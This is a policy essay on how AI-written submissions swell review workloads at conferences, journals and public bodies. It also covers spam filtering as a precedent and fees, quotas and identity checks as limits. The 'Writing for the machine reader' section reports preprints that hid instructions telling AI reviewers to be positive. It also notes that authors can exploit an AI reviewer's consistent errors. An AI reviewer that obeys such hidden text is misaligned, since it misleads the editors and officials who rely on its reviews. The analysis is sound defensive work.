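A body can weaken this mechanism by giving polish less influence on the outcome, for example by using a form to collect dates and documents instead of requesting an essay. The pressure is also weak where one person's success doesn't harm others. Benefit claimants, unlike a residents' group facing a developer, have no reason to worry that someone else's letter is better written.

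### Evidence from journals and conferences

Scientific publishing has the best data on these mechanisms, and its submissions have grown quickly. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, 2026) reports that NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, received 30,709 papers in 2026, up 42% in a year. Assuming two hours per review, it estimates that reviewing took 184,000 hours, three-quarters of them spent on papers that were rejected. A post on a statistics blog, *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is* (Jessica, 2026), reports that a recent submission round for the language-technology conference ACL drew more than 17,000 papers, up from about 10,000.

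It is less clear that growth makes review worse. In 2014 and again in 2021, NeurIPS gave some of its papers to two independent committees. Both times, the second committee rejected about half of what the first had accepted. If each committee had picked a quarter of the papers at random, the second would have rejected three-quarters of the first one's choices. *Can We Volunteer Out of the Peer Review Crisis?* (Tang, Handfield and Garcia, 2026) points out that the conference received five times as many submissions the second time. Despite this growth, decisions were about as inconsistent as before, although both experiments took place before ChatGPT was released.

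Evidence from ICLR, another large AI conference, points the other way. In *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (2026), Tang and colleagues estimated the error in the conference's review scores from 2017 to 2025 and found support for the idea that error grows with the volume of submissions. They estimate that the risk of rejection for a paper in the top tenth has risen from one in eight to one in four. They also believe that rejected papers return as new submissions and add to the volume, but they say they can't show this without records of where authors send their papers after a rejection.

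Resubmission may add a great deal to reviewers' workload. In *Science Utopia?*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated research communities in which language models played the researchers. When the population grew, the number of reviewers grew with it, and each still wrote about two reviews. When authors could resubmit rejected papers, the load rose to 6.64 reviews per reviewer. Stricter acceptance standards increased the work by 14%, because they pushed papers into later rounds.

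Both submitters and reviewers already use AI. Liu and Tan cite estimates that AI had written or modified 17.5% of computer science papers in 2024, and that reviewers had used AI for at least 15.8% of their reviews for ICLR 2024. If those shares applied at one conference and were independent, an AI-assisted paper with three reviewers would have had a 40% chance of getting at least one AI-assisted review. AI use has surely grown since. Policies on AI reviewing differ widely. Wu (2026) notes in *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* that two computer architecture conferences took different approaches in 2026: ISCA banned AI in reviewing, while ASPLOS allowed it with disclosure.

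The AI conference AAAI went furthest by giving every paper in full review an official AI review. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) reports that the system reviewed 22,977 papers in less than 24 hours. It gave no scores or recommendations and replaced no human reviewer. Submissions rose that year from about 15,000 to more than 30,000, according to *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026), but the increase came before any author had received one of these reviews. A rise the next year would also be hard to attribute to the AI reviews, since conferences without them are growing too.

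It is still uncertain whether AI makes review more accurate. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) found that AI reviewers picked up signals of paper quality with 66% to 83% accuracy, and that stronger models did better. The signals included citations and past conference decisions, which are unreliable guides to quality. *What happens when reviewers receive AI feedback in their reviews?* (2026) describes a randomised trial at ICLR covering more than 20,000 reviews. AI suggestions led some reviewers to revise their reviews, which became clearer and more informative, but such improvements don't necessarily lead to better decisions.

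Even a good AI review tool may not save enough time to keep up with rising submissions. *Fighting Fire with Fire* models a journal that replaces one of three human reviewers with an AI review that the other two also read. In one illustrative case, decisions become more accurate and reviewers spend 10% less time on each paper. An 11% rise in submissions would use up that saving, and submissions to the journal *Management Science* rose by 22% in 2025. The model takes the number of submissions as an input, so it can't show whether AI review would attract more.

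### Writing for the machine reader

People who know that software will read their submission first can tailor their writing to it. The crudest method is to hide instructions in the text. Liu and Tan report that 18 preprints in July 2025 contained hidden instructions telling AI reviewers to be positive. Software can look for hidden text, so this method is probably easier to stop than ordinary writing tailored to the software.

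Getting comments from an AI reviewer before submitting can improve a submission. Wu built a tool that gives authors comments from simulated reviewers, and tested it on 20 computer architecture papers. It identified many of the same problems as the human reviewers, and some they had not mentioned. Wu also cites trials of a Google tool at two conferences, in which 35.4% of theory paper authors found gaps that took more than an hour to fix. Fixing a gap in a proof improves the substance of a paper, whatever the author's motive.

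Whether AI review brings more submissions depends on what the software checks. If a planning tool compares an objector's claim about flooding with the council's records, the objector does best by supplying accurate dates. If it only scores how well a letter cites planning policy, a chatbot can write a high-scoring letter without any information about the site. Bichler and Gopal describe a journal, founded by AI agents, whose referees read only the text. The referees flagged 11 of 16 flawed drafts but also 10 of 16 corrected versions, so an author would have gained almost nothing by fixing the flaws.

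Bichler and Gopal also show how reviewers' preference for good prose can become harmful when polishing gets easier. Authors in their model divide their effort between substance and presentation. In the simplest version, the weight that reviewers can safely give to presentation is proportional to the effort polishing takes. If AI cuts that effort by 90%, the safe weight also falls by 90%, and a preference that used to be harmless may now draw effort away from the research. This assumes that polishing still takes some of the author's time. If AI does it instantly, it no longer competes with the research.

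*Fighting Fire with Fire* points out that reviewers who rely on the same AI review also share its errors. If the AI always overrates certain kinds of arguments, submitters will learn to use such arguments, because the error is consistent in a way that a human reader's passing lapse is not.

A journal can make such learning harder by keeping its AI prompts private and changing them occasionally. Public bodies may be less free to do this, because people affected by a decision have a stronger claim to know how officials reached it. Aida's proposal that agencies disclose their prompts would help the courts, but also anyone trying to tailor submissions to the software.

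### From journals to public bodies

The formal models describe journals, and several of their assumptions fail for a regulator, court or planning authority.

| Journals in the models | Public bodies | Likely effect on the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Editors can reject papers without full review | The duty to consider limits this | Stronger |
| Authors can try a rival journal | Usually only one body can decide | Weaker, although some people can reapply |
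| Reviewers are unpaid volunteers | Staff are paid, and a body with money can hire more | Weaker |
| Authors have no legal right of appeal | People can often appeal or sue | Mixed, since appeals correct errors but add work |
| The number of places is fixed | Most permits and benefits have no quota | Stronger, since new applicants don't reduce one another's chances |

The number of submissions also depends on the kind of error reviewers make. If overloaded officials approve doubtful benefit claims, more people with weak claims will apply. If they refuse doubtful claims, people with weak claims gain nothing by applying, but people with good ones will appeal, which moves the extra work to the tribunals. Errors in reviewing comments on a draft regulation give people little reason to send more, because the agency doesn't accept or reject individual comments.

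None of the government examples described so far shows that AI review raised the number of submissions. In some of the cases that Schmitz and colleagues collected, governments adopted AI tools in response to a surge, so the tools can't have caused the initial rise. The American patent office expanded its AI search while applications were falling, and the American tax agency received its flood of comments without any AI review.

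Most of the government tools are also too new, or too far from the final decision, for people to have responded to them. England's PlanAssist will offer a better test if it shortens the wait for a decision. The comparison between early and late adopters suggested in the planning section could also cover the number of applications and objections per household. If volume rises only where the tool is in use, that would be the first good evidence for premise 5. An equal rise everywhere would suggest that volume grew because AI made submissions easier to write.

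## Email spam as a precedent

No government example yet shows that AI review attracts more submissions, but emails have been cheap to send, and software has sorted them, for decades. Spam, or unsolicited bulk email, arrived in quantities nobody could read, so email providers used software to sort it.

### Cheap messages and the first filters

*Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) cites estimates that postal advertising cost $250 to $1,000 per thousand recipients. Sending spam cost less than $80 per million, so a spammer could make money even if almost everyone ignored the message. Laurie and Clayton estimated in *“Proof-of-Work” Proves Not to Work* (2004) that the average email user received about 80 spam messages and 45 legitimate ones a day.

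The first filters applied hand-written rules, such as blocking any message containing "Viagra". Spammers wrote "V1agra" instead, and the rule also blocked a doctor's email about the drug. In 1998 *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail*, by Sahami and colleagues, proposed that software should learn from messages people had already sorted. The programmer Paul Graham popularised the method in a 2002 essay, *A Plan for Spam*.

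Such a filter compares how often each word appears in spam and in wanted mail:

odds of spam = starting odds × ratio for first word × ratio for second word × …

Suppose half of a user's mail is spam, so the starting odds are 1 to 1. If "pills" appears in 8% of spam and 0.1% of wanted mail, its ratio is 80. If "discount" appears in 5% and 0.5%, its ratio is 10. A message with both words has odds of 800 to 1, or a 99.9% chance of being spam. Now add "meeting", which appears in 0.5% of spam and 10% of wanted mail. Its ratio is 1/20, so the odds fall to 40 to 1, or 97.6%. A filter that discards only messages above 99%, to avoid losing wanted mail, would discard the first message and deliver the second. (All these figures are invented. The method also treats words as independent, which they aren't, but it often sorts mail well anyway.)

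Spammers learned to pad their messages with ordinary words and to vary the text. Kanich and colleagues studied Storm, a network of hijacked computers that filled in templates from lists of phrases so that each recipient got a different message. They say that filters also led spammers to send more, and that blacklists of known spamming computers drove spammers to hijack other people's machines. This resembles the feedback loop in premise 5, although Kanich and colleagues describe it as background and don't measure it.

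### One sale per 12 million messages

Kanich and colleagues infiltrated Storm to find out how much spam earned. They ran some of the computers that passed orders from the spammers' servers to the infected machines, and changed the links in the outgoing spam to point to a harmless copy of the spammers' online pharmacy. The campaign lasted 26 days.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Messages addressed | 347,590,389 |
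| Accepted by mail servers (estimate) | 82,700,000 |
| Visits to the site | 10,522 |
| Attempted purchases | 28 |

The 28 purchases would have brought in $2,731.88, or about $8 per million messages. Sending the messages at the market price would have cost ten times as much, so the researchers suspect that Storm's operators ran the pharmacy campaign themselves. From the roughly 1.5% of the network they controlled, the researchers estimated that the whole campaign would earn about $3.5 million a year if it ran continuously. They warn against applying their sales rate to other campaigns. Still, the margin seems thin enough that even a small extra expense might make some spam unprofitable.

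*The Economics of Spam* (Rao and Reiley, 2012) estimated that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide. Each dollar of revenue therefore cost other people about $100. The true ratio would be higher because the cost estimate leaves out other countries.

### Charging senders in computing effort

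Two computer scientists proposed a way to deter junk email after one of them returned from a short holiday to 241 messages. *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail* (Dwork and Naor, 1992) suggests that a sender's computer should solve a puzzle for every message, taking perhaps ten seconds, while the recipient's computer checks the answer in a hundredth of a second. The puzzle depends on the message, the recipient and the time, so the sender can't reuse an answer. Ten seconds hardly matters to someone writing to a friend, but sending to a million recipients would tie up one computer for 116 days. Approved bulk senders could pay for a mathematical shortcut, and recipients could exempt people they know.

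Hashcash, which Adam Back invented independently in 1997, uses a simpler puzzle. The computer tries strings until it finds one whose hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, starts with enough zeros.

Both schemes would restore a costly signal without giving anyone more to read, unlike a demand for more elaborate submissions. But the puzzle has to be hard enough to stop spammers and easy enough for honest senders. Laurie and Clayton calculated the required difficulty for two cases. In the first, spammers buy their own computers, and the puzzle must make spam unprofitable. In the second, spammers use a million hijacked computers, and the puzzle must cut spam to 1% of normal mail.

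| | Spammers buy computers | Spammers hijack computers |
|---|---|---|
| Messages allowed per computer per day | 2,000 | 250 |
| Time per puzzle | 43 seconds | 346 seconds |
| Honest customers affected, by daily volume | 0.62% | 1.56% |
| Honest customers affected, by hourly volume | 5% | 13% |

Even the stricter limit was high enough for an average computer, which sent about 60 messages a day, leaving out mailing lists. But in the logs of about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider, some honest people sent far more than average. Many also sent their mail in bursts after switching on the computer, while a spammer's machine could solve puzzles all night. The calculation for bought computers also allows for honest senders whose machines are four times slower than the spammers'.

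Laurie and Clayton concluded that requiring a computational puzzle for every email was infeasible, because spammers who stole computing time would avoid most of the burden, while some honest senders would face a heavy one.

Later proposals tried to avoid burdening honest senders. Adam Back used Hashcash to help legitimate mail get past filters, without requiring it for delivery. Gardner-Stephen, in *Escalating The War On SPAM Through Practical PoW Exchange*, suggested requiring proof of work only for messages that a filter suspected. Both ideas still rely on a filter to judge the message.

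### Checking the sender

Email's original design let anyone put any address in the "From" line. Three standards now help receiving servers to detect forgeries:

- With SPF, the owner of a domain (the part of an address after the @) publishes a list of servers that may send its mail.
- With DKIM, the sending domain adds a cryptographic signature, which the receiving server checks against a published key.
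- DMARC links these checks to the address the reader sees, and lets the domain's owner say what should happen to mail that fails them.

A server can run all three checks without judging a message's content. Google began requiring some form of authentication in 2022, and the number of unauthenticated messages reaching Gmail users fell by 75%, according to a Google manager quoted in Vumetric's *Google unveils stricter anti-spam rules for bulk email senders* (2023). Spam itself may have fallen much less, because a spammer can register a domain and authenticate mail from it. But complaints then count against that domain, so the spammer has to keep finding new domains.

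Google and Yahoo announced stricter rules for bulk senders in October 2023, according to the software company SAP. 9to5Google's *Gmail targets spam by requiring one-click unsubscribe from bulk senders* (2023) reports that Google's rules apply to anyone who sends more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail addresses. These senders must authenticate their mail, offer one-click unsubscribe for commercial messages, and honor unsubscribe requests within two days. They must also limit spam complaints, and according to Google's guidance, those with a user-reported spam rate above 0.3% can't get its help with delivery problems. Google phased in enforcement during 2024, starting with temporary errors that gave senders time to fix their systems before it rejected their mail.

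Criminals can still get around these checks by using trusted systems. Kaspersky's *Spam and phishing in 2025* describes a campaign that put the domains of real industrial companies in the "From" line and sent the messages through a reputable cloud provider, so the technical data looked authentic.

### Forced delegation that people accept

Spam made up 44.99% of email worldwide in 2025, according to Kaspersky, down from the company's figure of 56% for 2017 (Bisson, 2018). For every 100 other messages, the number of spam messages fell from about 127 to 82. This may only mean that other mail grew faster, and the figures come from Kaspersky's own monitoring. Still, spam has not crowded out other email, even after decades in which sending it was nearly free. Fraud remains a serious problem. APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report* (2026) counted 425,808 phishing attacks in June 2026, the most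 in any month since April 2023.

Email remains usable because software does nearly all the sorting. *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* (Kumaran, 2023) says that Gmail's AI stops more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware and blocks nearly 15 billion unwanted messages a day. At exactly 99.9%, about 15 million a day would still get through. These figures don't show how many wanted messages the filters wrongly filter out.

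This is delegation under the test used earlier, because users would seldom notice if the filter were wrong. Few people check their spam folders regularly, and users can't check messages that a server refused to accept. Providers had no obvious alternative. At one second per message, sorting 15 billion messages a day by hand would take about 520,000 people working eight-hour shifts. No law required providers to filter this way, but the volume of email nearly forced them to.

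People accept spam filtering partly because most of its mistakes do little harm. A user can rescue a message from the spam folder or change providers, and a sender who gets no reply can telephone. The filter also only determines whether a message deserves the user's attention, and people still read and answer the mail that gets through. Spam filtering is therefore a good precedent for letting software sort messages, but a poor one for letting it decide who should get a benefit or a building permit.

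### Where the comparison fails

A mail provider can discard a message without telling anyone, but a review body has a duty to consider submissions and may have to defend its decision in court. Many spam filters would flag a sender like the Midlands resident who sent more than 500 emails about one housing scheme. But if one of those emails made a valid point about road safety, the council would still have to consider it.

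Filters can also discard messages that would help stop abuse. APWG, an industry group that collects reports of phishing, says mail systems sometimes stop users from forwarding phishing emails to it because the systems treat the reports as harmful. A council's filter could likewise block a forged objection that a resident forwards as evidence of fraud.

Spam is unwanted almost by definition, but a planning objection can be unwelcome and still correct. Suppose a council trained a filter on objections that its officers had found useless, most of them written by chatbots. The filter would learn to recognise phrases common in chatbot writing, and might discard a chatbot-written letter that gave accurate dates for every flood on the site. The officers' labels could also be biased, because strong objections make more work for them than weak ones.

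Mail providers also learn about their mistakes quickly, because users report spam that reaches the inbox and rescue wanted messages from the spam folder. A regulator may learn that it missed a comment only when someone sues, and most people whose comments it overlooks will never know. Email users can't rescue a message that never reaches them either, but when a server refuses a message, the sender usually gets an error notice. A review body could likewise tell people when it has set their comment aside as a duplicate, and let them point out anything it missed.

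The incentives also differ. Storm's operators earned less than a thousandth of a cent per spam message, so filters could hurt them by letting fewer through. A successful benefit claim can be worth thousands of pounds, so, as with journal papers, rejecting nearly all weak claims may not deter people once a chatbot can write one in minutes.

### Lessons that carry over

The most useful lesson is that checking the sender can reveal things that reading the text cannot. Storm changed the wording of its messages, but it couldn't as easily hide which computers sent them. Kanich and colleagues found that most mail domains accepted a smaller share of a computer's spam after it appeared on a blacklist. The blacklist may not have been the cause, because filters may also have learned to recognise the messages by then.

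AI-written campaigns create the same problem for review bodies. Software that matches text may fail to connect 20,000 differently worded letters, but the account or company that sent them may still link them. In the South Coast air quality case, staff contacted people named on letters and learned that names had been used without their owners' knowledge, which staff could not have established by analyzing the wording.

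Email authentication alone would not have solved that problem. A campaign company can authenticate every message it sends from its own domain, but this proves only that the company sent the letter, not that the resident named in it agreed. The review body would also have to check the resident's identity and consent, or require the company to prove both.

Google's bulk-sender rules also avoid burdening everyone, because the 5,000-message threshold exempts ordinary users. A puzzle for every email would have slowed down honest people along with spammers. A regulator could similarly require any organisation that submits comments for more than, for example, 100 people to register and keep proof of their consent. The threshold would have to suit the institution, since 500 emails is a trivial number for Gmail but a lot for a planning officer. Campaigns could also split their letters among many accounts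 to stay below the threshold, so the regulator would still need a way to tell whether those accounts belonged to different people.

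## Fees, quotas and identity checks as alternatives

Email providers had little choice but to let software sort the mail. Under Premise 3, review bodies are in a similar position because they can neither add enough staff to keep up nor refuse to read what they receive. But a body may be able to reduce what reaches its staff, or increase what they can handle, and still leave every decision to people.

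Schmitz and colleagues divide the possible responses into suppressing demand and increasing capacity. Governments can suppress demand by making submissions harder to send, or by making success worth less, for example through narrower eligibility. They can increase capacity with more staff, redesigned services or AI. Making submissions harder is usually quickest, because a body that already takes payments can raise a fee almost at once. Narrower eligibility keeps working however capable AI becomes, but it usually requires legislation and also hurts people who never used AI.

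### Fees and refundable deposits

In the earlier example about writing effort, a hearing is worth 5 units to anyone. With AI, a submission takes 0.2 units of effort for a person with a good case and 0.6 for a person with a weak one, so everyone submits. A flat fee must be above 4.4 (5 − 0.6) to deter the weak cases and below 4.8 (5 − 0.2) to keep the good ones. At a fee of 4.6, a person with a good case comes out 0.2 ahead, compared with 4.8 without the fee and 3 before AI. The fee restores the signal by taking nearly all of the hearing's value, though the body can spend the money on reviewers.

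The range is narrow because AI has left so little difference between the two groups' costs. A refundable deposit creates a new difference if reviewers can tell good cases from weak ones. Suppose the body returns the deposit to 90% of people with good cases and 10% of people with weak ones. A deposit of D then costs people with good cases 0.1D on average and people with weak ones 0.9D. It deters weak cases if D is above about 4.9, and it doesn't deter good ones if D is below 48. At a deposit of 5, someone with a good case still gains 4.3 on average.

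The advantage shrinks quickly as review becomes less accurate:

| Deposits returned (good cases / weak cases) | Deposits that separate them | Good case's average gain at the lowest such deposit |
|---|---|---|
| 90% / 10% | 4.9 to 48 | 4.3 |
| 70% / 30% | 6.3 to 16 | 2.9 |
| 60% / 40% | 7.3 to 12 | 1.9 |
| 50% / 50% | 8.8 to 9.6 | 0.4 |

When reviewers do no better than a coin toss, the deposit amounts to a flat fee of half its size. *AI and Publication Commons* shows, in a model of leading journals, that overload can push a body toward this situation. In a related argument summarised by the economist Gans, Scott Cunningham expects journals that can't easily judge quality to rely on higher fees instead.

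People also have to judge their own chances correctly. *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap* (Lawford, 2026) cites a survey of authors at a large computer science conference, in which the median author expected a 70% chance of acceptance when the true rate was about 25%. If people with weak cases were equally sure of getting their deposit back, deterring them would take a deposit of almost 15. People with good cases would still gain on average, but they would first have to find three times the value of the hearing in cash.

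Many people could not afford to pay a refundable fee upfront. Fourie (2026) points out in *The Price of Submission* that a later refund doesn't help someone who lacks the money today. A fee charged afterwards, whatever the outcome, would deter the same people as an upfront fee without requiring savings, provided the receiving body could collect it.

In British employment tribunals, a judge who thinks an allegation has little reasonable prospect of success can require the claimant to deposit up to £1,000 to pursue it. The judge first asks what the claimant can afford. The deposit saves hearing time but not reading time, because the judge has to study the claim before ordering it.

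The same tribunals tried ordinary fees, with worse results. From 2013, a claimant could pay up to £1,200 to take a case to a hearing, and the number of claims fell by about two-thirds. In *UNISON v Lord Chancellor* (2017), the Supreme Court struck the fees down because they kept people from enforcing their rights. The court noted that the share of successful claims had fallen, although ministers had expected the fees to discourage weak claims. Many awards were small compared with the fee, so even a person with a strong claim could reasonably decide not to bring it.

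### When a fee only moves the work

A fee can shorten one queue and lengthen another. Fourie models economics journals, where authors send a paper to one journal at a time and can try a lower-ranked one after a rejection. If each attempt has a 50% chance of leading to another, up to five attempts in total, a paper generates 1.94 submissions on average. If authors always try again, it generates five.

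If a top journal introduces a submission fee and some authors go straight to another journal instead, the top journal has less to review, but referees as a whole may write just as many reports. The fee reduces the total only if some authors give up, make fewer attempts, or move to journals that use fewer reports per paper. In Fourie's census of 500 economics journals, 34 of the top 50 charge for submission and only one of the bottom 50 does, so authors who want to avoid fees have plenty of choice.

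Most public bodies have no direct rival, but people can often turn to another office instead. A person who can't afford a tribunal's fee may complain to an ombudsman, send an information request or write to a legislator, usually for free. The fee reduces government's total work only if the person gives up or the other office can deal with the matter in less time.

Long waits also deter submissions in Fourie's model, so a journal that takes a year to decide can hold submissions down with a smaller fee than a faster journal would need. A public body that clears its backlog might therefore need a higher fee to keep volume from rising.

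A fee can also pay for more review. *One Prompt, One Paper* (Lopez-Lira and Seyfi, 2026), which Lawford cites, derives the best fees and review capacity for journals facing AI-driven growth. Fourie shows how much review the income can buy. The median fee in the census is $143. If half of all submissions went to three referees each (an invented figure), there would be an average of 1.5 reports per submission, and the journal could pay about $95 per report. Whether that would produce more reports depends on how referees respond to payment. A public body can instead use fee income to hire staff, though it then has to train them.

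### When quotas beat fees

A quota limits how many submissions each person may send, so anyone with more must pick the best. Lawford compares quotas with fees in a model where authors have several papers each and know which of their own are better. The table applies the model's formulas to authors with ten papers each, where the papers' values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The quota and the fee both let through an average of two papers per author.

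| Rule | Average value of the papers reviewed |
|---|---|
| No limit | 0.50 |
| Quota of two per author | 0.86 |
| Fee that deters all authors equally | 0.90 |
| Fee that deters half the authors twice as strongly | 0.80 |

The fee does better than the quota when it affects everyone equally, because an author with four excellent papers can submit all four. In the last row, the more sensitive half submit nothing, however good their papers are, and the others fill the space with weaker ones. The quota can do better even with smaller differences in sensitivity. In this example, a standard deviation of about 15% of the average is enough. The quota does better still if the fee most deters the authors with the strongest work.

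If AI gives each author 20 papers to choose from, each still submits two under a quota of two, and the average value of the submitted papers rises to 0.93. This requires authors to rank their own work well, but they don't need to know how good it is in absolute terms. They seem reasonably good at ranking. Lawford cites a study of a machine-learning conference in which authors' rankings of their own papers predicted later citations better than reviewers' scores did.

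A quota could suit patents, research grants and information requests, where some people could file many submissions. It does little for benefit appeals, because someone with only one appeal has no others to choose from. It also wouldn't stop a surge of newcomers, such as the one in self-filed Australian patent applications.

### Three limits in practice

The magazine *Clarkesworld* simply closed submissions in February 2023, after receiving about 500 machine-written stories and 700 others that month. It reopened the next month. Its editor, Neil Clarke, was reluctant to charge writers or verify their identities because that would have shut out many new authors and authors abroad. The nearest equivalent for a regulator is the closing date of a comment period, but limiting the time people have to write no longer limits how much they send, now that they can use AI.

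The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, has accepted no more than six applications a year from each lead researcher since September 2025. The limit also covers researchers who lead a project jointly, so a team can't avoid it by changing whose name comes first. The official notice, NIH (2025), says that AI had enabled researchers to submit more than 40 applications in a single round, but that few researchers averaged more than six a year. The cap therefore protects well against extreme cases but probably reduces the total number of applications only slightly. The NIH does not appear to have published results.

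The third case is arXiv, where researchers post papers before peer review. Its monthly submissions rose from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026. Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has limited each person to two submissions a month and three under consideration at once. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, calls this a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports that arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions in October.

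October is a day longer than September, so the daily rate rose by only about 1%. Over the previous two years, submissions had grown by an average of nearly 3% a month. One month is too short to show whether the cap slowed this growth, so the record total doesn't show that it failed.

The cap probably affects few people. October's papers could all have come from about 21,000 submitters sending no more than two each. If 1,000 people had been sending five papers each (an invented figure), the cap would remove at most 3,000 papers, or 7% of September's total, and ordinary growth could soon replace them. The cap applies only to the person who submits a paper, not to its other authors. The blogger telescoper (2026) expected large collaborations to take turns submitting, and five co-authors could still submit ten papers a month. Lawford adds that a quota doesn't control how many people submit.

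The total may also be the wrong measure of success. Gault (2026) quotes Thomas Dietterich, chair of arXiv's editorial advisory council, as saying that a small share of authors were taking up a disproportionate amount of the volunteer moderators' time. Because of this, other people's papers could wait days or weeks. If the cap gave those authors a fairer share of attention, it helped even though the total rose. Figures on submissions per person and moderators' hours would show whether it did.

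Avasthi (2026) objects that arXiv has tied the pace of science to the time its volunteers can spare, and notes that even rejected papers count towards the limit. A researcher who can produce three good papers a month now has to hold one back. That is a real loss, but without a cap those papers might wait behind 20 poor ones from someone else.

Other organisations have tried to stop co-authors from taking turns submitting. AFA's *Call for Papers*, for a conference session on AI-written finance papers, lets each author submit one paper and appear on at most three. The *California Management Review* found its caps insufficient and added a fee in September 2026, according to Lawford.

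### Checks, forms and appointments

Other measures limit who can submit, or how much work each submission takes.

| Measure | What it reduces | Whom it may shut out |
|---|---|---|
| Identity check | Forged names, and one person posing as many | People without documents, or with reason to fear giving their name |
| Length limit | Reading time per submission | People with complicated cases |
| Structured form | Reading time and follow-up questions | People whose problem the form didn't anticipate |
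| In-person step | Bulk filing and fully automated filing | Disabled people, carers and people who live far away |

Identity checks would help with forged letters like those in California, but not with real people who each send text written by a chatbot. Schmitz and colleagues recommend digital identity systems for the most exposed services, because software can then enforce a limit per person and fill in details the government already has. But identity checks don't make claims shorter, and the researchers' dataset includes a surge in the complexity of online court claims in South Korea, which has a mandatory digital identity system. A public body can check a person's identity in confidence and publish the comment without a name, which would protect a tenant who objects to a landlord's scheme.

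Length limits have become easier to justify because people who use a chatbot to write ten pages can also use it to cut them to one. Cutting the Manchester objections from 1,000 words each to 300 would remove 70% of the reading. People could get around the limit by sending several short letters, so it should apply to each person's total.

In-person steps use some of the staff time they are meant to protect. A 15-minute appointment for each of 1,000 applicants takes 250 hours. In-person steps make most sense where an official would have to speak to the applicant anyway.

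### More staff and simpler rules

Hiring more staff leaves judgement with people and shuts nobody out. It works well for a one-off rise in submissions but becomes expensive if they keep rising. In the queueing example in the first section, a body with capacity for 100 files a week received 110, so its backlog grew without end. Adding a fifth more staff raises capacity to 120, and once the old backlog is cleared, the average file takes a tenth of a week, or half a working day. But if submissions rise by 20% a year, about the latest increase in British information requests, the body needs twice as many staff within four years.

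Changing the rules can remove the reason to submit. A government that already knows who qualifies for a benefit can pay it without an application. Schmitz and colleagues also describe a Dutch reform aimed at firms that challenge property valuations on behalf of homeowners. It stopped the firms from collecting fees on certain types of requests, so they had less reason to file in bulk. Homeowners could still object. Larger reforms can take years and often need legislation, so they seldom help with a surge that has already begun.

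### What the law allows

Schmitz and colleagues warn that many of these measures are illegal in some places or of uncertain legality, and urge governments to find out which they can legally use before they need them. Their legality differs a great deal between the four sectors.

| | Comments on US rules | US patents | US federal courts | English planning objections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fees | None; would probably need a new law | Yes, with discounts | $405, with waivers | None; would probably need a new law |
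| Cap per person | Hard to square with the duty to consider | Would probably need a new law | Only by order against people who abuse the system | Hard to square with the duty to consider |
| Identity | Anonymous comments allowed | Applicants must name the inventors | Parties must normally give their names | Councils can refuse anonymous letters |
| Length | Web form has a limit, but people can attach files | Extra charges for long applications and many claims | Limits on briefs | Mostly guidance |

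Comments and planning objections have the weakest limits on volume, but officials can answer repeated points together. Courts and patent offices have to deal with each case separately, but they can charge fees. Bodies that can do neither, such as the German social courts, are the most exposed to rising volume.

Fees don't always hold volume down, either. Self-represented cases in American federal courts rose quickly despite the filing fee. A fee high enough to stop such a rise might face the same objection as the British tribunal fees.

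### Who bears the limits

Fees, quotas and identity checks tend to fall hardest on poor people and occasional users, while organised parties find ways around them. Under a cap of two filings per person, a company can make 40 by using the names of 20 employees, while a person acting alone can make only two. A £50 fee is trivial for a developer but may be a week's food for a tenant. A campaign firm can collect proof of identity from its supporters far more efficiently than they could each work out how to provide it. Rationing could therefore leave officials hearing mainly from people who were already good at getting their views across.

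Having no limits also restricts access if it leads to long queues. The delay does most harm to people who can't wait, such as a claimant who has lost rent support, so a fair assessment of a limit compares its harm with that of the delay it prevents.

A body can also set the limit well above ordinary use, as the NIH did. If a council could charge £20 for each objection after a person's third in a year, most neighbours would pay nothing, but 500 objections from one resident would cost £9,940. American patent law already favours occasional users by steeply cutting fees for inventors with modest incomes who have been named on no more than four earlier applications.

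To deal with filers who split their submissions among several names, a body can count filings by the party that pays for them or benefits from them, and make it an offence to lie about who that is. This should work fairly well for patents and lawsuits, where the owner or claimant usually has to come forward to get anything. It works badly for anonymous comments, and a determined company could still file through others.

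Some limits don't involve money. According to Lawford, a public administration journal will allow each author three submissions a year from January 2027, of which the editors may reject no more than two without full review. A limit on failures works somewhat like a deposit, and courts do something similar when they restrict people who repeatedly file hopeless claims. Like a deposit, such a limit is fair only if the decisions about what counts as a failure are fair.

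Waivers can protect poor people from fees. In *Peer Review 2027*, Munger supports submission fees as a way to make authors do more of the evaluation themselves, and thinks the resulting inequality can be reduced. In Fourie's census, 88 journals have waivers for authors in low-income countries. But waivers also bring in more submissions and less money per submission, so the fee for everyone else may have to rise to keep the number of submissions the same.

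Fees, quotas and identity checks don't help much when thousands of people each make one honest claim that they would once have given up on. These people would stay under a per-person cap and pass an identity check, and a fee high enough to deter them would also deter good claims. A body in that position needs more staff, shorter forms or simpler rules.
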